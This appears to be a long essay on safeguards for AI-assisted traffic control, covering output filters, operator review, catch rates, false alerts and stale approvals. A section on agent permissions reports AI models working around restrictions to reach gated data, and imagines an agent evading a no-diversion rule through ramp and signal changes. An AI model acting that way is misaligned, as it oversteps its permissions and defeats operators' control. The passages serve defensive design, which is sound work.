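Shi (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, describes such a filter in detail. A conventional forecasting model first proposes an action, such as extending the north-south green. If traffic is changing quickly or the best two options are close, a language model reviews the proposal and replies in a fixed format. The filter then processes the reply:

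1. If the reply is in the wrong format, the filter discards it and uses the original proposal.
2. It checks that the green will last between 10 and 45 seconds and that the yellow is exactly 3 seconds.
3. It checks whether a waiting pedestrian or an emergency vehicle rules out the action.
4. If the recommendation breaks a limit, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action or returns to the original proposal.

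If the green has already lasted 25 seconds and the model recommends 10 more, the total is 35 and the filter accepts the extension. If the model recommends 30 more, the filter cuts the extension to 20 so that the green ends at 45 seconds.

Cutting a recommendation to the nearest permitted value makes sense for small excesses. But a model that recommends 300 more seconds has probably misread the situation, and the filter would still give that approach the longest green allowed. Returning to the original proposal and alerting an engineer would be safer. The model's reply also includes its own safety check, but this can't replace the filter because a model that gets the timing wrong can get the check wrong too. Shi calls the paper's results illustrative and says actual simulation results should replace them, so the paper offers a design but no evidence of how well it works.

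The language model in *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) controls the lights only indirectly. It changes a setting in a conventional controller, such as the number of vehicles a lane can handle, and the controller works out the green times. If a crash blocks half of the western approach, the model can lower the capacity set for that approach, and the controller then plans for the reduced flow. The design did well with two types of controller in four simulated cases, but nobody has shown that it works on a street.

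Wei and colleagues warn that a language model might give green time to a blocked approach. A timing filter would allow this, since 30 seconds of green is legal even if a lorry is blocking the lane. They try to prevent such errors by giving the model relevant records of past incidents and having the same model check the reasoning. Unlike a timing filter, this check can test whether an action suits the incident, but the model may repeat its mistake when checking its own answer.

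The monitor in *LIDSA* (2026) works more like a conflict monitor. In this design for a junction without signals, a language model decides which approach goes first, and separate software watches small areas of the road called tiles. If two vehicles on conflicting paths are in the same tile, the software slows the later one to 2 m/s until the tile is clear. The rule applies even if the model's decision was wrong or out of date. But a car going 10 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs 16 metres to slow to 2 m/s, so the rule prevents a crash only if it takes effect early enough.

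Language models can also help engineers write signal plans. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one to turn an engineer's description into phases and times, while ordinary scripts do the calculations and flag conflicting movements or walk signals that are too short. In a test with 306 descriptions, the tool was more than 94% accurate, so up to 18 plans were wrong. The scripts can catch a plan that breaks a rule, but a plan that gives 24 seconds to eastbound traffic when the engineer asked for westbound may break no rule. To catch that error, the engineer has to compare the plan with the original request.

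*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 multimodal agent systems across transport, published up to 3 August 2026. Four dealt with signal control or public operations, and none of the four had been through a controlled trial in real traffic. The review would miss a system that a city runs without publishing a study. It still reasonably concludes that hard limits, monitoring and fallback should stay outside the language model.

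### What a guard can and cannot check

A guard can check a command's form and range: whether it is in the right format, whether a green is long enough, whether two movements conflict, or whether a speed limit is too far above the next one. It can do this thousands of times a minute. It cannot check whether the command suits the situation unless someone has turned the relevant facts into data and written a rule for them.

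A guard can make a sensible command worse. Suppose I-24 is icy but traffic is still moving at 65 mph. If the software chose a limit of 30, the speed-matching guard would raise it, possibly to 70, because the guard checks the limit against traffic speed, not the road surface. An operator who knows about the ice can set a maximum of 40, which would hold because it takes effect after speed matching.

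Authorities can make a guard cover more situations by storing a longer minimum green for a hospital approach, or by having the filter reject extra green for any approach that the incident log lists as blocked. The first rule will waste green time whenever the hospital road is closed, and the second works only if somebody has logged the blockage. Neither rule would stop a diversion onto a street with a burst water main that only one operator knows about.

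## Whether an operator's check catches bad recommendations

An operator can stop a diversion past a burst water main only if they know about the burst. Refusals are rare, but the Federal Highway Administration says they "remain a failsafe in some cases". When operators rarely refuse, the approval rate alone cannot show whether they would still catch a bad recommendation.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 recommendations are bad. A careful operator refuses four of the bad ones and, by mistake, two good ones. A careless operator refuses six at random. Both approve 94, but the careful operator stops four bad recommendations for every 100 reviewed, while the careless one stops about one for every 330 reviewed.

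Judging an operator's check requires two rates. The catch rate is the share of bad recommendations that the operator refuses or corrects, and the false-refusal rate is the share of good ones that the operator refuses. An operator with a low catch rate accepts too many bad recommendations, often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. An operator with a high false-refusal rate rejects too many good ones. The same operator can have both problems, and fixing one can make the other worse. Control room staff seldom know either rate, but experimenters can measure both because they decide which recommendations are bad.

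### Accepting bad recommendations

The experiments closest to road control are in Morar's doctoral thesis, *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (University of Birmingham, 2018). Morar worked with a control room in Grenoble, France, that was preparing to take on ramp metering.

In the first experiment, 16 students and three Grenoble traffic managers each judged 32 recommendations to raise, lower or keep the rate at a ramp meter. They were to accept a recommendation only if it fit a graph of traffic on the ramp and all four panels on the screen referred to the same ramp. A mismatch between panels represented a sensor fault or a mix-up in the data. Eight of the 32 recommendations met both conditions.

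The traffic managers got 97% to 100% right, as did three of the students. The other 13 students easily spotted recommendations that did not fit the graph. But when the recommendation fitted and the panels referred to different ramps, they caught only about one in eight of these errors. Eye-tracking of seven students showed that the weaker ones concentrated on the graph, although they glanced at nearly every panel. Morar suggests that they expected the computer to fail at the hard task of choosing a rate rather than the easy task of using the right data.

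Morar sorted the students into groups by their scores, so one group was bound to do worse. That group's mistakes are informative because most were of the same kind. A real fault of this sort occurred in San Diego in 2014, when detector readings were wrongly rejected. Comparing ramp numbers is also a poor use of a person's time, since a fixed rule could do it for every recommendation.

In the second experiment, nineteen students made up to 128 decisions each, half with a computer that was right 25% of the time and half with one that was right 81% of the time. They averaged 90% correct with the worse computer and 94% with the better one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Morar and Baber (2017) concluded from this experiment in *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* that people tended to accept the better computer's suggestions even when those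 suggestions were wrong.

The thesis's figures support only a mild version of that conclusion. With the better computer, the students' review raised accuracy substantially, from 81% to 94%. Even if every remaining mistake came from accepting a bad suggestion, the students would still have caught about two-thirds of the bad ones. But missing as many as a third would be hard to accept when the suggestion is to divert traffic past a school.

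Morar also tried two ways of making the students think harder. One was to require them, in half the trials, to select a reason for their decision. This raised the median decision time from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds and, with the better computer, slightly lowered accuracy. Some students said they had treated selecting a reason as a separate task. Requiring a reason may be useful for the record, but an authority should not count on it to improve the check.

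The other idea was to hide the computer's suggestion until the student had answered. According to the thesis, this did not affect accuracy, but the conference paper's abstract reports that the order did affect performance. The thesis deserves more weight because it came later and includes the statistical tests. A control room could still easily test hiding the suggestion for itself.

Agreement with a computer is weak evidence of trust in it, as a third experiment illustrates. Twenty-four people with no experience of traffic management chose ramp-meter rates with computers that were right 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. They agreed with the computer in 24%, 49% and 78% of cases, respectively. The journal article *Ecological interface design the proximity compatibility principle* (2019) concludes that they adapted to the computer's reliability without any feedback. However, people who ignored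 the computer and made the same number of mistakes at random would have agreed with it in about 23%, 47% and 74% of cases. Most of the agreement probably arose because the person and the computer had each found the right answer.

### Refusing good recommendations

An operator who distrusts the software can cancel out its benefits by refusing plans that would have helped. Starke and Baber found this pattern outside traffic control in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* (2020). They asked 36 people to look for financial fraud, first alone and then with software that highlighted important information. They told some participants that the software was 100% reliable and others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability.

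Only the people who believed the software was perfect followed it systematically. Their median accuracy rose to 100%, and they took half as long. In the other groups, the person and the software together did worse than the software would have done alone. Telling people the true figure of 90% was apparently enough to make them prefer their own judgement, which was significantly worse. But it would be false to tell operators that any traffic system is perfect, and those who believed it would probably follow the system's wrong recommendations too.

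Human review improved the result in Morar's second experiment, where the computer was 81% reliable, but worsened it in the fraud task, where the computer was 80% or 90% reliable. The most likely reason is that anyone who read Morar's panels carefully could work out the right answer. The experiments on pairs of people that Morar reviews are consistent with this explanation. Two people who are about equally good at a task do better together than either does alone, but a much weaker partner can make the pair do worse than the stronger person would alone.

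This suggests that operators should review the parts of a traffic recommendation that depend on conditions they may know about. An operator who knows that a street has flooded or that a football match has just ended can overrule the software with some confidence. But operators have hardly any basis for overruling a simulation's estimate that one set of ramp rates will save slightly more time than another.

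People also refuse advice that they would have given themselves. Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested this with sixteen air traffic controllers and trainees at Shannon in Ireland (*Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, 2014; described more fully in Westin's *Strategic Conformance*, 2017). The participants first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft by hand. About two weeks later they saw the same conflicts again, rotated and with new names so that nobody would recognise them. Each now came with a recommendation that they believed was the software's. Half of the recommendations were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable one.

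| Recommendations | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75% |
| A colleague's solution | 57% |
| In heavy traffic | 75% |
| In light traffic | 57% |

The controllers refused 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page about the follow-up project, gives 61, which makes no practical difference.

The follow-up work gives little support to the idea that controllers refused advice because they disliked machines. Five controllers who received advice labelled as either human or automated said they preferred the human adviser. Their decisions hardly reflected this preference, although five people are too few to settle the matter. Another analysis found that controllers were consistent in their broad strategy, such as which aircraft should pass in front, but inconsistent in details such as whether to turn an aircraft left or right. They may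 also have learned better solutions between the two sessions. Some of the 64 refusals were therefore probably changes of mind.

The researchers had told the controllers that each recommendation would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Most refusals therefore reflected a preference for another safe option. A traffic authority would be wrong to count every refusal as a caught error, just as it would be wrong to count every approval as a careful check.

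Controllers accepted recommendations more often in heavy traffic, but the reason is unclear. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully, but they may also have accepted it more often because help is more valuable when they are busy. All the recommendations were workable, so the experiment does not show whether the controllers would have accepted bad ones too. The result is still a reason for road authorities to measure separately how well operators catch bad recommendations in busy hours.

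Westin also compared management by consent with management by exception and found no difference. The controllers had 15 seconds to respond and rarely let the time run out, so the rule for unanswered requests hardly ever applied.

All claims of human bias in this field call for some caution. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to find biased decisions. Only 10 gave participants the information a perfectly rational person would need to choose correctly. In the other 29, people who looked biased may have had no way to do better. An operator who approves a bad plan because the screen left out a closed road likewise lacked the information to choose correctly, and more training would not help.

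### What the approval screen should show

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for monitoring AI. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Morar's weaker students could see the ramp numbers but failed to notice that the numbers differed.

San Diego's plan scores, for example, were hard to interpret. Dion and Skabardonis report that the score changed format several times, beginning as the total change in person-hours of delay and later becoming a percentage. An operator could sensibly have ignored a score as small as the 0.29 for Westview Parkway. But because the percentage depended on which roads the system counted, an operator who ignored every small score could also have rejected a plan that saved many person-hours.

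A better screen would give the operator the evidence, the predicted effect, the uncertainty, the alternatives and the cost of refusing. An invented example for a diversion might read:

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Two lanes blocked north of Junction 12, confirmed on camera at 5.08 p.m. Detector readings are 2 minutes old, and 3 of 40 detectors are using historical data |
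| Predicted effect | 60 fewer person-hours of delay in the next hour, out of 900. People on Harbour Road lose 15 of their own |
| Uncertainty | In 16 of the last 20 similar incidents, the result was between 20 person-hours worse and 110 better |
| Alternative | Longer greens without the diversion sign: 35 fewer person-hours |
| If refused | Signals keep their present timings, and the queue should reach Junction 11 by 5.25 p.m. |

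The uncertainty comes from past results because a model's own confidence can be high when its data is wrong. An operator who knows that Harbour Road is busy with schoolchildren can choose the alternative instead of refusing everything. The last row is included because San Diego always scored doing nothing as 0, which can easily look neutral even when drivers face 900 person-hours of delay.

A screen with all this on it has to be quick to read. Morar's third experiment compared two screens with the same information. One kept ramp rates and queues in a separate window, while the other put them on the map and brought up the right camera automatically. The combined screen cut the median decision time from 14.3 to 10.1 seconds because people found the information sooner. Accuracy did not differ significantly, with a median of 90% on the combined screen and 95% on the other.

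On the combined screen, though, people did significantly worse with the 20% reliable computer than with the 80% reliable one, but not on the older screen. Morar suggests that too much integration may make people complacent. The evidence for this is thin, but a control room testing a new screen should include some bad recommendations in the test, not just measure how quickly operators respond.

The display can also influence what the operator considers a good solution. In another of Westin's studies, nine trainee controllers used two displays of the same conflicts. They understood the more detailed display better and, when using it, more often resolved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed. A traffic screen that emphasizes motorway delay might similarly lead operators to approve plans they would have questioned if the screen had shown pedestrian waiting times.

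Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, propose giving the operator a verdict as well as evidence. Their software, SPOT, examines the recommendations of a learned signal controller:

1. It draws 100 actions from the controller's own preferences for the current traffic. Most will usually be the same, and the rest show what else the controller might have done.
2. It simulates the result of each different action, then repeats the process until it has looked three decisions ahead.
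3. It compares the controller's most likely course with the runner-up, using trends in waiting time, queues and the controller's confidence.
4. It gives the operator a short paragraph labelled TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE, with the main reasons. If the label is INTERVENE, the paragraph also names a better signal phase.

This covers the predicted effect and the alternative better than the common method of listing which inputs influenced a choice. In the test on one simulated junction, a stopped vehicle blocked a lane for ten minutes, beyond the range of the sensors. SPOT displayed INTERVENE even though the sensors reported light traffic and the controller strongly favoured its own choice.

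The timing makes the warning less impressive. The controller acts every five seconds, so the warning came only 10 seconds after the vehicle stopped, when hardly any queue could have formed. More than four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, SPOT displayed TRUST. Both outputs may have been right about the best phase at that moment, but two examples do not show that the method can reveal a hidden blockage. The method also relies on a simulator, which in the test presumably contained the stopped vehicle. A simulator of a real street would contain it only if somebody had reported it.

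Gozlan and Goldman plan to test SPOT with operators but have not yet done so. Those tests should check whether operators read more than the label, since someone who accepts recommendations without reading them may well accept a TRUST label without reading further. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that explanations do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

### More requests than one person can check

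Even a perfect explanation takes time to read. The controller in SPOT's test makes 720 decisions an hour, and Tennessee's speed-limit controllers make 134 a minute, so nobody could review them one by one. The limit is much lower than that for requests that need a proper check. If an operator receives 24 requests an hour and each check takes 3 minutes, the work adds up to:

$$24 \times 3 = 72 \text{ minutes of checking per hour}$$

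An operator with no other duties would fall 12 minutes further behind every hour. If phone calls, cameras and message signs take up half the operator's time, the operator can handle at most 10 requests an hour.

Requests can queue even when the operator has enough time to check them all, because they tend to arrive in bunches. At 16 requests an hour, the same operator would be busy for 48 minutes of the hour on average. But if requests arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes before the operator opens a request.

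Operators are more likely to speed up than to let requests pile up. An operator who handles 24 requests in the 30 minutes available has 75 seconds for each, and the log will contain the same approvals as if each check had taken three minutes. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can encourage this rushing by rewarding people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An authority should therefore time some careful checks and then limit each operator's requests to the number that can be checked with that much care, by approving small actions in advance, combining related requests or adding staff.

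Operators may also miss bad recommendations when they get very few requests. San Diego's system planned responses to about four events a day, and very few of its plans went ahead. Operators had time to check a plan but little chance to learn to recognize a bad one. People are also poor at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring.

### Why most alerts can be false

Many requests begin with an alert that something has happened on the road. Suppose a detection system makes 10,000 checks a day across a city, and ten of them coincide with a real incident. It detects 90% of incidents and gives a false alarm in only 1% of the other checks, which sounds like a good detector. The share of alerts that are real is:

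$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} \approx \frac{9}{109} \approx 8\%$$

The system produces nine real alerts a day and about 100 false ones. Reviewing each alert takes 3 minutes, so operators spend nearly five and a half hours a day on them, or 36 minutes for every incident they confirm. For half of the alerts to be real, the system's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 checks to about 1 in 1,100.

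An operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 92% of the time and would miss every incident. Rejecting too many alerts in this way is a reasonable response to experience, so it is hard to train away. Research that Westin reviews also suggests that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's and take time to trust the machine again.

Better detection is the most direct remedy, and England's stopped-vehicle radar shows that it is possible, since only about 5% of its alerts are false. A city could also require a second source, such as a camera, to confirm a detection before alerting anyone. If the second source is as good as the first and the two err independently, there would be about eight real alerts a day and one false one, but the system would miss about two incidents in ten instead of one. The two sources will also tend to fail together in fog or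 heavy rain, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Measuring the check

Control rooms have no established standard to follow. *Human-AI Collaboration in TMC Operations* (Katsafanas, 2025), a proposal on behalf of a US research committee on freeway operations, called for a study of which measures best evaluate operators and AI working together. It described the best way to combine the two as "undefined". The proposal's web page lists it as not funded.

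An authority cannot work out the catch rate from its ordinary records. A refused plan never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked, and an approved plan can fail because of a second crash that no reviewer could have foreseen. The most direct solution is for the authority to plant recommendations it knows to be bad and count how many the operators catch. Airport security has long used a similar method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

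The planted cases should include different kinds of error, such as a recommendation that sends traffic down a closed street, one that uses signal timings from the wrong junction, and one that relies on detector readings that are an hour old. Results should be reported separately for each kind, because a combined score can hide a failure on one of them. If Morar's weaker students had caught every bad recommendation that did not fit the graph, they would have scored about 70% overall, even though they almost never noticed mismatched data.

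The test should also include good recommendations, because an operator who refuses everything would catch every bad one. The authority can take them from past incidents in which a plan clearly helped. It can also use Westin's method and show operators a disguised version of a plan they approved a month earlier. If they refuse a quarter of those, many of their refusals of new plans probably also reflect personal preference.

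Small tests give only a rough estimate of an operator's catch rate. If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted cases, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range is 71% to 87%. A single control room will probably need a year of combined results from all its operators to tell whether a new screen has helped.

The time an operator spends on each request is easier to record but less informative. In Morar's first experiment, decision times were similar for right and wrong answers. A very short time is still a warning sign, since nobody can check a diversion through 15 signals in two seconds. A long time may only mean that a phone call interrupted the operator.

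The authority should also test whether operators and software do better together than either does alone. It can replay recorded incidents in three ways: with the software's recommendation taken automatically, with operators who cannot see the recommendation, and with operators who review it. If results are worse with review than with automatic acceptance, as in the fraud experiment, the authority should find out why before adding more review.

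In a live control room, an operator who spends three minutes checking a planted recommendation to divert traffic may notice a real crash late. Staff who know that some recommendations are fake may hesitate over genuine ones, or suspect that managers are collecting evidence to blame them. Frequent tests also make bad recommendations more common, so operators may be more alert during the test period than usual.

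Most of this is avoidable. The authority can tell staff that tests take place, reveal each one as soon as the operator has answered, and report results for the team instead of for individuals. The software should withdraw a test the moment a real incident begins, and it must be unable to send a planted command to equipment on the street. For signal retiming, the objection is weak because an engineer has days to decide and a planted case takes a few minutes.

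The objection to live tests is stronger for incident response, because tests would be most dangerous in the hours when they would be most informative. Those tests belong in training sessions with recorded traffic, which show how well operators can check recommendations but not how well they do so under the pressure of a real rush hour. To find that out, an engineer can take a random sample of the plans approved in busy hours and review them the next day, using only the information available at the time. The engineer will also miss some bad plans, but won't have other requests waiting.

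## Failures that an attentive operator may not see

Some bad plans will get past any reviewer because the information on the screen is wrong, out of date or incomplete. An authority can reduce careless acceptance by sending operators fewer requests, but that does not help an operator who reads everything and still sees no sign of a problem.

### Correct readings treated as faults

In San Diego, the data service often rejected correct readings from just past a crash because so few vehicles were getting through. Dion and Skabardonis report that the historical data used instead of those readings caused sudden, wide swings in the plan scores.

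Suppose a detector just past a crash normally counts 6,000 vehicles an hour and now counts 900. With the true count, the system forecasts 1,000 person-hours of delay if nobody acts. A diversion would save 90 of them and score 9. With the historical count, traffic past the crash looks normal, and the forecast drops to 400 person-hours. The same diversion now adds 12 because it slows the side streets, so it scores −3. If the count stays near the level at which the data service rejects it, the score can jump between 9 and −3 from one evaluation to the next while nothing changes on the road.

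An operator would take a score of −3 as a good reason to leave things alone. Even regular review did not expose the problem quickly. The agencies met almost every week from February to October 2014 to go over recent events and plans, but they did not correct the fault until November, eight months after official operation began.

The correction stopped the system from discarding low counts as faulty. A more general safeguard is to compare each detector with its neighbours. A broken detector often counts nothing or repeats the same number while the detectors on either side report ordinary traffic, but past a crash, every detector as far as the next entry ramp should report light, fast traffic. The software could also hold any plan whose score has changed sharply when the event has not.

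An accurate low traffic count can mean either that few people are travelling or that a crash is holding thousands of them back. When live traffic differed from the usual pattern, San Diego's system adjusted its demand forecast by a single factor for the whole corridor. Low counts past a crash could in principle have lowered that factor while the queue was growing.

Missing readings are harder to notice than wrong ones. The San Diego team identified 49 junctions on city streets that needed better detectors. Upgrading all of them would have captured 80% to 85% of trips in the corridor, but the team upgraded 39 to save 30% of the cost and accepted capturing 73%. Another 33 junctions at the ends of motorway ramps, where diverted drivers join the streets, needed work that Caltrans did not finish until late 2014 or early 2015. For most of the first year, the forecasts were probably weakest at these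 ramp junctions, where a diversion would have had its first effects.

The recorded location of an incident can also be wrong. In November 2014 the team added data sources to help the system locate incidents more accurately. If a crash is half a mile before an exit but is logged half a mile after it, the sign will direct drivers to an exit they can reach only by queuing past the crash. An operator can catch this error if a camera covers the spot.

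Newer AI systems have not yet been shown to handle such problems better. Sabir and colleagues reviewed 42 transport systems and found none that had been fully shown to handle missing, uncertain or conflicting data, and none with substantial evidence about how it fails.

### A bug that passed the tests

In April 2014, a month after official operation began, San Diego's team corrected a previously unnoticed bug in the score calculation. Their list of changes does not describe the bug, but even a small error could make a plan wrongly qualify. Suppose a plan cuts delay from 1,000 person-hours to 800. The correct score is 20, the saving as a percentage of the original delay. Dividing the saving by 800 instead would give 25, which looks just as reasonable on a screen but meets that April's minimum for putting a plan into effect.

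The system had been through months of testing, including a 30-day trial run in January 2014, and the bug had probably been there all along. The final tests checked that commands reached the signals, ramp meters and signs, and that the devices returned to normal when an event ended, so a system could pass them even if it calculated a score incorrectly.

The agencies also had a tool for comparing forecast travel times with observed ones. This is a good way to find a poor simulation, but it would miss an arithmetic error made after the simulation. To find such an error, engineers need cases with known answers. A plan identical to doing nothing must score 0, and one that halves the delay must score 50. Doubling the number of people in every vehicle must leave the score unchanged.

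Someone should rerun these cases whenever the method changes, as it often did in San Diego. In May 2014 the team narrowed the area that counted towards the score, and in June, for aggressive responses, they extended it to 5 miles downstream and 15 miles upstream of the incident. A plan could therefore score differently in July than in April with the same traffic.

### Stale approvals

An approval is stale if it takes effect after the conditions it was based on have changed. The timeline below is hypothetical but uses timings from San Diego, where a full evaluation took about 15 minutes and an agency might have 5 minutes to respond.

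| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5.10 p.m. | The system starts to evaluate responses to a motorway crash, using the latest detector readings |
| 5.25 | The simulation finishes. The best plan sends drivers along Harbour Road, and the system asks the state and the city for approval |
| 5.26 | The city's operator looks at Harbour Road on camera, finds it clear and approves |
| 5.27 | A second crash blocks one of Harbour Road's two lanes |
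| 5.30 | The state's operator, who has checked the motorway, approves, and the commands go out |
| 5.52 | The plan reaches the end of its 22-minute minimum running time |

Neither operator made a mistake. But if Harbour Road can now carry only 800 vehicles an hour and already carries 700, another 500 an hour from the motorway will make the queue grow by 400 vehicles an hour. By 5.52 it will be nearly 150 vehicles longer.

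San Diego's team had a related problem because it had set the minimum running time of a plan at 15 minutes, which was too short to cover the next evaluation, the request for approval and the reply. When another event occurred while a plan was running, the system sometimes dropped its response to the first event and responded only to the newer one. In autumn 2014 the team raised the minimum to 22 minutes, which gave the system time to prepare a replacement plan that accounted for both.

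The longer minimum running time prevents a response from being dropped too soon, but it can also keep a response running after it has become harmful. In the timeline, it commits Harbour Road to seven more minutes of diverted traffic, which adds about 47 vehicles to the queue, unless an operator overrides the plan.

A better safeguard against stale approvals is to recheck the conditions just before the commands go out. The software doesn't have to run a new simulation, only confirm that the event still has the same location and number of blocked lanes, that every road in the plan is open, and that nobody has logged a new event on the detour. At 5.30 this check would have stopped the diversion, as long as somebody had reported the second crash in the three minutes since it happened. The software could then send the plan back to both operators with the change highlighted.

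The check should cover only conditions that would change the decision. Traffic always changes somewhat in 20 minutes. If each plan depends on ten conditions, and each condition has a 5% chance of drifting out of range, about 40% of plans would fail the check, and operators would soon ask to have it switched off.

An operator who checks a plan carefully at 5.30 cannot foresee a crash at 5.31. The plan therefore also needs conditions for stopping it early, such as a blocked lane on the detour, even if its minimum running time has not passed.

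Other responses end too early. San Diego's system originally set congestion events to end after two hours. In October 2014, the team extended this to 24 hours to follow more of them until the congestion cleared.

### Two acceptable plans on the same street

Mill Road can carry 1,600 vehicles an hour and currently has 1,100. One plan, for a motorway crash, would send it 300 more, and another, for a burst water main on a parallel street, would also send it 300. The road can handle the 1,400 that either plan alone would produce, but both together would bring it to 1,700 and a queue would form. If a different operator approves each plan, each will have read a forecast that is accurate only for that plan on its own.

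San Diego's scoring method could have hidden the problem further, because it counted a street some distance from the incident only if a plan changed that street's level of service. If both plans slow Mill Road slightly without changing its level of service, neither score includes the street.

The system had some protection. If two trouble spots were close enough together, it treated them as one event and planned a single response. Its simulation also included measures already in force, but a second evaluation that started before the first plan took effect could easily leave that plan out. The timer that kept a recently used device out of the next plan would not have helped on Mill Road either if the two plans used different signs to send traffic there.

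The software could prevent this by reserving road space. Mill Road has spare capacity for 500 vehicles an hour, and the software reserves 300 of that when it recommends the first plan. The second plan also needs 300, but only 200 remain, so the software looks for another route or shows an operator both plans side by side. If an agency refuses the first plan, the software cancels the reservation. The authority should leave some capacity unreserved, because navigation apps may already be sending drivers down Mill Road without notifying the control room.

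Small automatic changes can add up in the same way. Eight extra seconds of green let through about four more cars. If three junctions that feed the same short street all add those eight seconds in the same cycle, 12 more cars arrive. The street may have room for only ten, even though each junction has stayed within its own limit. The authority therefore also needs a rule for the street, such as allowing only one of the three junctions to add green at a time.

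### Actions in the wrong class

An auto-approval class can also be soundly defined but include an action that does not belong in it. This is most likely when the class depends on a label that someone else can redefine.

San Diego's system labelled congestion events as low, medium or high impact according to the length of the queue. By December 2014 the agencies had noticed that it rarely responded to low-impact events, and they wanted to test how it would. They deliberately changed the limits so that many more events would count as low impact. The starting point for the low category went from 0.9 to 0.5 miles, for medium from 1.0 to 1.5 miles, and for high from 1.2 to 2.5 miles. If those are the lengths at which each category begins, which fits the effect that Dion and Skabardonis describe, the labels changed as follows:

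| Queue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 miles | Below the lowest category | Low |
| 1.3 miles | High | Low |
| 2.0 miles | High | Medium |

The agencies did this openly, as a temporary trial in four phases. The first phase considered only messages on the public information service, and later phases added signals, ramp meters and finally motorway signs. But if another team had already approved automatic signal changes "for low-impact events", that approval would immediately have extended to queues of 1.3 miles, although nobody had changed its wording. An operator who looked up the event would have seen it labelled "low" and seen no reason to object.

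A class should therefore refer to measured quantities, such as a queue shorter than 0.9 miles. Before anyone changes a shared setting, the software should run the past month's events through the old and new versions of the setting and list every action that would switch between automatic and manual approval. The class's owner can then object before the change takes effect.

Labels based on dates can fail too. San Diego's rule that allowed detours past schools in the summer holidays would have mislabeled a route past a school that was running summer classes. A list of the days each school is open takes more work to maintain but avoids this mistake.

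The software that proposes an action should never choose its class. A separate program should work out the class from the command, including the device, the old and new settings and the duration. Any action that fits no class should go to an operator.

### Permissions for AI agents

This separation matters more when the recommendations come from an AI agent that can plan several steps and try another approach when one fails. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models worked around restrictions, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee. An authority therefore cannot rely on telling an agent what it may do, and has to enforce permissions outside the model.

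An agent told not to divert motorway traffic might slow the ramp meters and lengthen the greens on a parallel street until drivers diverted themselves. Each command could be within its limits. Withholding access to the message signs would not prevent this, because the agent would not need them. The authority would also have to limit the combined effect, for instance by capping the extra traffic that the agent's changes may bring to the street in an hour.

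The agent should not hold the passwords for any device. It should send each request to a separate program, which checks it against the approved classes and is the only one with access to the signals. If the program refuses a request, it should end the task and notify a person, because an agent that can keep trying may eventually find a gap in the rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar arrangement in the company's own testing, where a classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A classifier can miss things, so a control room should use one only in addition to fixed permissions.

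### False data and talking crosswalks

Bad readings may also be deliberate. Security researchers have found, mostly in simulation, that a small amount of false vehicle data can cause an adaptive signal to give green time to nearly empty approaches while long queues build on others. This data can be harder to detect than an ordinary fault because an attacker can keep every value within a believable range.

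An operator might notice on camera that the traffic data doesn't match the road at one junction, but not at 200. Software can compare sources that are hard to falsify together, such as vehicle data and detectors in the road. If the vehicle data shows 40 cars waiting and the detector counts only five during a long green, the signal should return to its stored plan until someone has found out why. This comparison works only if the sources are independent, and feeds from two different companies may both come from the same phones.

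Limits on automatic actions also reduce the harm that false data can cause. If software can take at most 3 minutes of green a day from a side street, false data cannot make it take more. An adaptive system with a wide range of permitted timings can do more harm, which is a reason to narrow the range whenever its data sources disagree.

People have already tampered with signal equipment on the street, though without affecting the lights. In April 2025, crosswalk speakers in the Californian cities of Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City began playing recordings that mocked Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg instead of the usual "walk" or "wait" (ABS-CBN, *Silicon Valley crosswalks hacked to mock Musk, Zuckerberg*, 2025). A Palo Alto spokesperson said that the tampering affected 12 downtown junctions and that the city had switched off the voice announcements there (WDEF, *Crosswalk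 Buttons Hacked To Sound Like Musk, Zuckerberg*). A few days later, similar tampering in Seattle used an imitation of Jeff Bezos (Language Log, *Crosswalk protest art*, 2025).

*Simulated Musk, Zuckerberg voices are speaking from hacked crosswalk buttons* quotes a city statement, taken from press coverage, that the signals otherwise worked normally. A control room that monitored only lamps and timings would probably have received no alarm. Most people who heard the recordings could look at the light, but a blind pedestrian could not. Switching off the voice removed the real messages along with the false ones.

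Authorities should therefore include pedestrian equipment in their inventories and security checks, even if no traffic plan uses it. They also need a way to restore it quickly. For voice announcements, that could mean keeping replacement units in stock and a priority list that starts with the crossings blind people use most.

### When the centre, the network or the software fails

City signals can normally keep running without a control room. The controller at each junction switches to its own stored timings if commands from the centre stop.

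| What fails | What the signals usually do | What can mislead an operator |
|---|---|---|
| The recommending software | Keep their present plan, or return to the stored plan for that time of day | An absence of requests, which looks like a quiet hour |
| The control centre or its link to the street | Run stored timings, in many places with adjustments from the junction's own detectors | A map that still shows the last readings it received |
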